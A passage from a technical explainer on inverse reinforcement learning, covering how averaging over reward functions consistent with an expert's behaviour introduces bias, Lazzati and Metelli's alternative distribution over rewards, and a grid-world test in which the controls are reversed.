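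However, an average requires weights, and weighting objectives equally can still favour some behaviours over others. If every direction of θ is equally likely before the analyst sees any data, A is the best of the original three options with probability 32%, B with 25% and C with 43%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform distribution over bounded rewards can have the same bias in Markov decision processes. They replace it with one that makes every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal. Their distribution depends on the original environment, so the policies may not be equally likely to be optimal in another one.

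With these weights, the centroid is, up to scale and a constant, 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. The shaping terms disappear because positive and negative values of v cancel, and the penalties on the avoided actions average to the same number. The analyst can estimate this reward from recordings alone. If the expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least 10% of trajectories, 76 trajectories are enough to recover the reward exactly with 95% probability.

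If the expert instead follows the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is log π(a | s). Averaging over the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour therefore gives a reward that only restates the policy.

The arbitrary choice matters when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert that moves right for a few steps on a grid and then stops. They then reversed the controls, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. In the squares the expert had visited, the policy computed from the centroid tended to repeat the expert's actions. That policy is right if the expert cared about which actions it took but wrong if it wanted to reach the square where it stopped, and the original demonstrations are consistent with both goals.
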